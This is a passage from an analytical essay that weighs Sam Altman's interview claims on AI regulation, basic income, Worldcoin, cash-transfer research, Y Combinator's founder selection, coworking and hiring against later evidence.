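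Later, when OpenAI announced its stock market filing, Altman published a post opposing control of AI by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that fear of AI escaping human control could itself concentrate power, because frightened people might "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE interpreted this as a criticism of Amodei, who favors more government regulation.

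Just over two weeks later, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's call for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wanted common tests, independent assessments and incident reports from the few labs that build the most capable systems, and asked governments to define when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed four California bills and acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. He did not propose that a regulator approve each model before its release.

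Lehane answered Altman's worry by arguing that public rules would "reduce, not increase, the concentration of power", because frontier labs now largely write their own rules. His argument is persuasive as long as the rules come from elected governments and outsiders check compliance. Rules can also protect large companies if small rivals can't afford to follow them, which is why he wanted startups exempt. The exemption helps firms far from the frontier more than it helps a new lab trying to catch up with OpenAI.

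After the Musk trial, Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that she found it odd that for-profit companies run by people like Musk and Altman are developing such an important technology without a government-led effort. Licenses and audits do not change who starts the projects and sets their goals.

### Income, coins and shares

Altman was much more definite in 2019 about sharing the gains. He called universal basic income (UBI) "so obviously the right thing to do" as a matter of social justice and thought it would unlock a lot of human potential.

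Cowen objected that voters dislike paying immigrants "for free and forever", so a country with a UBI might close its borders and leave humanity worse off overall. Altman said this was the argument against UBI he sympathized with most, but that he "would take the trade" and push for more high-skill immigration. That doesn't quite answer Cowen's objection, because poor people who move to a rich country can gain far more than a basic income would give a citizen already there, and most of them aren't the engineers and founders Altman wanted to let in.

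Altman didn't expect countries to adopt UBI soon, so he imagined giving every person on Earth a coin in a network that everyone believed in. He co-founded Worldcoin in 2019. The project, now called World, scans people's irises with a metal sphere to check that nobody signs up twice, and gives them digital tokens in countries that allow it. It launched publicly in July 2023. Privacy concerns led Kenya to suspend it within weeks and Spain to order it to stop collecting data in March 2024.

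Worldcoin could help tell people from bots and duplicates, which any worldwide payment would need to do, but it doesn't solve the larger problem of where the money comes from. A token is worth only what somebody will pay for it, and giving one to everybody doesn't create more food or housing. Worldcoin limited its supply to 10 billion tokens for the first 15 years and set aside a quarter of them for its developers, investors and reserves, which leaves less than one token for each person alive.

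Altman gave a better answer about funding in "Moore's Law for Everything", a March 2021 essay. He proposed that the United States impose an annual tax of 2.5 percent on the value of large companies, payable in shares, and of privately held land, payable in cash. Every adult citizen would get an equal part of the proceeds. He started with $50 trillion of companies and $30 trillion of land, assumed that both would double in a decade, and subtracted 15 percent because the tax would lower their value. That leaves $136 trillion, and a 2.5 percent tax on it would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults.

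The plan would make every citizen a shareholder, so it extends the corporate form, which he had praised in his conversation with Cowen. Unlike the coin, it needs a government strong enough to tax the world's largest companies, and it would pay only Americans. In 2019, however, he had spoken of distributing AGI's benefits fairly "among citizens of the world".

### The cash study

An audience member asked Altman in 2019 about Finland's basic income experiment. He thought the Finns had stopped it and said he "would have loved it if there were results to discuss". Finland published the first results 11 days later. In the first year, people who received the payments reported better well-being than a comparison group but were about equally likely to work.

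Altman was already backing a larger trial, which grew out of YC Research's basic income project. OpenResearch, as the group later called itself, recruited 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. It chose 1,000 of them at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and paid the rest, the comparison group, $50 a month. The payments ended in 2023.

The results, published in July 2024, were mixed. Recipients spent more on food, rent and transport, and gave more help to others. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job. They received $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group, but their other income was about $1,500 a year lower, a drop of about 13 cents for every extra dollar. Stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the gains faded by the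 second. The researchers found no clear move into better jobs, though some recipients became more interested in starting a business.

This counts against Altman's strongest claim, that a UBI would transform how much human potential the world unlocks. Three years of $1,000 a month relieved some hardship and gave people some free time. A permanent income might have larger effects, especially on children. Altman had them in mind when he told Cowen that UBI could give more people a good start. We can also learn little from the study about a world without enough jobs, because its recipients could still find work and other people's earnings paid for the grants.

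### Will there be jobs?

While talking about schools in 2019, Altman mentioned AI putting 80 percent of the world out of work. He raised it only as a hypothetical, but he didn't treat it as absurd. By May 2024 he was wondering aloud about "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a slice of a future model's computing power to use, sell or donate. Like shareholders, recipients would own part of what produces the wealth, but the value of their slice would depend on the market for AI.

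He sounded less worried about employment in August 2026. He told Senra that the world would soon see its greatest boom in people starting small businesses, and admitted that he had expected far more disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023. He said that companies have to change their software, budgets and staff roles before they can use a new model, and that this delay would make the transition "smoother and slower".

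Small businesses may not replace lost wages, however. In October 2025 Altman told Cowen that profit margins would fall dramatically on most goods and services. Cheap AI makes it easier for competitors to start companies too, so customers may benefit more than owners. People without much work would still need an income to buy anything, which is the problem he wanted UBI to solve in 2019.

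## What did he say about founders and startups, and does it hold up?

Altman was most confident in the 2019 conversation when he talked about founders, since picking them was his job. He thought investors should find talented, original people, back them, and trust them to "drift towards the right ideas". He told Cowen that people wrongly think of venture capitalists as visionaries who know what will happen.

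Altman looked for founders with determination, speed, vision and communication skill. He put vision first in one answer and determination first in another, so he probably had no strict ranking. He said that founders have to persuade many people to join them, and that speed is about the only advantage a startup has over a large company. He might once have put raw IQ first, but had come to think that most successful founders are "pretty smart, upper-middle-class people" with grit and an unusual view of the world.

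Altman's most concrete evidence, in the Conversations with Tyler transcript, was a small program he had written years before to measure how fast founders answered his email. Those who ran billion-dollar companies took minutes on average and the bad ones took days, though he didn't remember the exact data. The gap is large but hard to interpret, because Altman sorted the founders after he knew how they had done, and someone whose company is failing has a reason to put off answering an investor. Averages can also mislead, since a founder who answers nine emails in five minutes each and forgets the tenth for ten days averages about a day. A fairer test would record response times in a founder's first week at YC and compare them with results years later.

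### Ten minutes in a room

YC chose its companies after ten-minute interviews. Altman said it had met about 10,000 companies in person and had never, as far as he knew, made a big mistake at that stage. He thought five minutes would usually be enough. He expected that YC made far more mistakes with the roughly 23,000 applicants a year it never met.

Altman didn't say what he counted as a big mistake. He presumably meant rejecting a future giant, since many startups fail and funding one of them would hardly count. YC hears about some of those giants, but it rarely learns what rejected founders would have done with its money, advice and contacts. That help also improves the results of the founders it picks. Altman himself said that YC makes companies happen that otherwise wouldn't.

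Suppose, with invented numbers, that YC interviews 1,000 teams and picks 200 at random. Each team has a 5 percent chance of success alone and a 10 percent chance with YC's help. On average, 20 of the 200 funded teams succeed, and so do 40 of the 800 rejected ones. YC's picks succeed at twice the rate of its rejects, even though it chose them at random. Nobody finds out that another 40 of the rejected teams would have succeeded with YC's help.

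YC surely does better than it would by picking startups at random, but its record can't show how much better. YC could learn more by funding a random sample of the teams it was about to reject and comparing them with its picks. Funding twenty such teams would have cost $3 million in 2019.

Paul Graham told Cowen in Conversations with Tyler (2023) that YC keeps a list of successful companies it turned down. One of them sent mass email for its customers. The first reader gave the application a C with the comment "spam company", nobody else looked at it, and the company later went public. After that, at least two people read every application. YC made this mistake at the application stage, which fits Altman's account, but Graham didn't say how many companies on the list had reached an interview.

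Graham was more cautious than Altman about judging determination. He said everyone tries to seem tough in a YC interview, so he asked founders about things that had gone wrong and listened for what they did next. He thought ten minutes of working with founders was enough, and that interviewers rarely change their minds after seven minutes, though this doesn't mean they are right. Altman thought that if you meet enough founders and watch what becomes of them, you learn what to look for. But that kind of learning needs quick and complete feedback, and YC gets most of its feedback years later, from the companies it funded.

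Research on pitches supports Graham's caution. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma (2025) used machine learning to score founders' facial expressions, tone of voice and word choice in pitch videos. They write in VoxEU that they collected more than 1,100 videos from applications to an accelerator, the kind of program YC runs. Ten more seconds of smiling in a one-minute video was associated with about a 15 percent higher chance of investment, according to UBC Sauder, Hu's business school. But among the startups that won funding, those with warmer and more passionate pitches did worse afterwards. Hu thinks investors probably lower their standards for them. An interviewer who asks for stories may judge founders better than investors who only watch a video and can't ask questions. But Altman wanted great communicators, and an interviewer can easily mistake charm for communication skill.

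Forecasting without interviews is difficult too. Big successes are rare and take years to appear, so Benhenda (2026), in *YC Bench*, instead scored the 196 startups in YC's winter 2026 batch shortly before Demo Day. Google mentions from before the application deadline were enough to pick out 6 of the 11 top performers. However, startups score higher for being visible on the web, and how a startup does in its first three months is weak evidence of whether it will ever be worth billions.

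*What Matters Most?* (2025), a meta-analysis of models that predict startup success, ranks founder and team traits fifth among types of predictors, behind basic facts about the company (such as age, location and size), its investors, its online momentum and its funding history. This is weaker evidence against Altman than it seems, because many teams that apply to YC have no investors or funding history yet, and the founder traits in these models are things like university rank and years of experience, which he didn't claim were decisive.

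### Where founders come from

Altman said successful founders very rarely have hugely successful parents or grow up in real poverty. Levine and Rubinstein (2016), in *Smart and Illicit*, found a milder version of this pattern among American business owners. They used a survey that began following 12,686 young people in 1979, and counted those who later owned incorporated businesses as entrepreneurs.

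| Early background | Incorporated owners | Salaried workers |
|---|---|---|
| Family income in 1979, in 2010 dollars | $71,384 | $57,894 |
| Average percentile on an aptitude test | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| Lived with two parents at age 14 | 83% | 76% |
| Had used force to obtain something | 8% | 4% |

The owners tended to come from fairly comfortable homes and to score somewhat above average on tests. Teenagers who both scored well and broke rules were especially likely to become incorporated owners. Altman had listed "edge" among the traits of good founders, and he may have meant the same thing. But these firms were mostly small, with a median of two employees when the owner started full time, and few can have resembled the companies YC funds.

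Even if YC's founders fit the pattern, upper-middle-class people aren't necessarily better at founding companies. They can more easily afford to fail, and investors who expect founders to have that background will fund more of them. Altman had just described himself in the same terms, as upper middle class and pretty smart.

Altman did see part of the problem. When Cowen asked how YC would recognize Aretha Franklin when she was an unknown single teenage mother, Altman said he would fund her for her grit, but that YC might reject her application before anyone met her. He wanted to interview all 25,000 applicants. This was plausible, since ten-minute interviews would take about 4,200 hours in total, or two years of full-time work for one interviewer.

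### Network effects and the case against coworking

Altman said YC ran itself like one of its own startups, with a brand, a community and a network effect, meaning it became more valuable to each member as more joined. He thought this set YC apart more than its skill at choosing whom to fund. He complained that other venture firms tell startups the network effect is all that matters, but prefer to stay small themselves.

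The 1,900 companies YC had funded by 2019 could form about 1.8 million pairs, and twice as many companies could form 7.2 million, but most of those pairs will never meet because founders don't gain time as the network grows. Altman admitted he didn't know where the limits were. The winter 2026 batch was slightly smaller than the winter 2019 batch, but YC now runs four batches a year instead of two, so its intake has perhaps doubled. That is still far from the first tenfold increase he wanted.

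He also thought founders of different startups could spend too much time together. YC gave its startups no shared office, and he considered this the decision that most set it apart. He compared a coworking space to a band-pass filter because it screens out the best ideas as well as the worst. The best ideas had all sounded bad to him at first. He argued that four people working on their own can keep believing in such an idea, but in a shared office other people laugh at it, and the founders switch to something plausible that will never matter.

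The neighbors also stop the worst ideas, but an investor loses more from this than it saves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they keep YC from investing $150,000 in each of ten worthless companies, and also in one that would have returned a thousand times its investment. YC would save $1.5 million on the worthless companies and miss out on $150 million from the good one.

OpenAI could serve as an example of an idea that sounded bad. Altman said at a YC event in June 2025 that 99 percent of the world had thought its founders were crazy to try for AGI (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Elon Musk later emailed them that they had no chance of success, and Altman went home wondering whether Musk was right. But most ideas that sound crazy really are bad, and people hear less about them because their founders aren't invited to speak.

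Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied 251 startups in one of the largest technology coworking buildings in the United States. The managers filled empty offices from a waiting list, so founders had little say over their neighbors. Startups within 20 meters of each other were 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt web software that the other already used. Beyond that distance, startups on the same floor influenced each other no more than startups on different floors did. A kitchen or other common area on the way between two startups extended this range to about 30 meters.

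Founders do copy the people around them, as Altman said, but Roche and colleagues found signs that copying can help. Startups with moderately diverse neighbors were the most likely to raise money, if they went to the building's weekly lunches. YC had a similar arrangement, bringing its companies together once a week.

Still, adopting a neighbor's software is very different from giving up a strange idea, and the study had no comparison group of startups with their own offices. Only about 3 percent of the startups in the building raised more than $1 million, which is too few to test Altman's main worry that coworking keeps startups from becoming rare, huge successes.

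### A wave, thirty cities and fusion

Cowen suggested in 2019 that technology was in a lull and that the next big ideas might come from established companies. Altman agreed about the lull, but he predicted a bigger wave led by new companies, which would beat the incumbents again. He said the next $100 billion startups might work on synthetic biology or nuclear fusion.

AI is arguably that wave, and a new company, OpenAI, did start the rush. Altman recalled at the YC event that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had seemed impossibly far ahead when he and his co-founders were planning OpenAI in 2015. But Cowen's objection has partly held up. Google is still one of OpenAI's main rivals, and OpenAI has relied on Microsoft for money and on Microsoft and Oracle to run its data centers.

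Altman's forecast about cities has held up less well, at least for AI. In 2019 he thought the Bay Area's costs might soon outweigh its network effects, and he expected some 30 smaller startup centers to grow up around the world. When Cowen asked him on Conversations with Tyler in October 2025 whether San Francisco would remain the West's center for AI, Altman replied, "Yes, I think that's the default," though he added that he loved the city and was biased. Other kinds of startups may have spread out as he predicted, but the biggest wave, in AI, was concentrated in the Bay Area.

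He also predicted that by early 2029 there would be net-gain fusion, which he defined as getting out "more electrons than we put in". In 2022, a US laboratory got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel, but the lasers drew roughly a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the reaction produced. No machine had met Altman's definition by October 2025, when he told Cowen he was still very bullish.

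### St. Louis, twice

In both interviews Cowen asked how Altman would revive St. Louis, giving him a budget of $200 million in 2019 and $1 billion in 2025. In 2019, Altman said he would set up a venture fund with good partners and invest in strong startups if they moved there. He would bring in enough startups at once to form a network in one part of the city, and might offer them a higher valuation. In 2025, he proposed something like YC for founders working on AI. He had forgotten his first answer and took the similarity as a good sign.

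Cowen wondered whether moving AI startups to St. Louis would work against the clustering in the Bay Area. Altman thought he could do it, though most people couldn't, but admitted this might be "hopelessly naive". The best startups have the most offers and the most to lose by leaving, so a fund that requires a move will tend to attract founders with fewer choices. A higher valuation partly makes up for that. But the companies will need more money later, and as Cowen had remarked in 2019, venture capitalists often get a company to move next to them.

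### Hiring and delegating at OpenAI

Altman brought much of his YC method to OpenAI. He said at the YC event that hiring smart, driven, productive people who work well in a team gets a company 90 percent of the way. When he read YC applications, he skipped the résumé and went straight to the most impressive thing the applicant had done.

He also recommended hiring for "slope, not Y intercept", meaning how fast someone improves rather than where they start, because a fast learner eventually overtakes a better-qualified slow one. He had told Cowen much the same in 2019, when he called a person's rate of improvement the most important thing to evaluate. But he admitted that it's hard to see in one meeting, which is somewhat at odds with his confidence in ten-minute interviews.

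In October 2025, Altman told Cowen that he liked to take longer to get to know chip and device makers before trusting them with a project, because hardware takes more capital and time and mistakes cost more. The same reasoning defends YC's short interviews better than their supposed accuracy does. A bad pick cost YC $150,000, and it made hundreds of picks a year, so it could afford to be wrong often.

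Altman had also begun asking job candidates how they use AI. He considered it a "yellow flag" if they used it only as a better search engine, and a good sign if they had thought seriously about how their work would look in three years. Cowen objected that candidates would lie, since they know they are talking to OpenAI.

In 2019 Altman called himself a good leader and a weaker manager, a combination he thought common among founders. OpenAI's staff supported him in the board crisis of November 2023, which is evidence that he leads well, though they also had shares to protect. He now delegates a lot, and told Cowen in 2025 that this was the only sustainable way he knew to get more done. He also said the person in charge of product strategy was much better at it than he was. Delegating can make up for weak management if the people he chooses manage well, but he still has to notice when they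 don't.

Altman expected to delegate much more eventually. He told Cowen that an AI would someday clearly run OpenAI better than he could, and that he pictured himself staying on for the public side of the job while the AI made the decisions.
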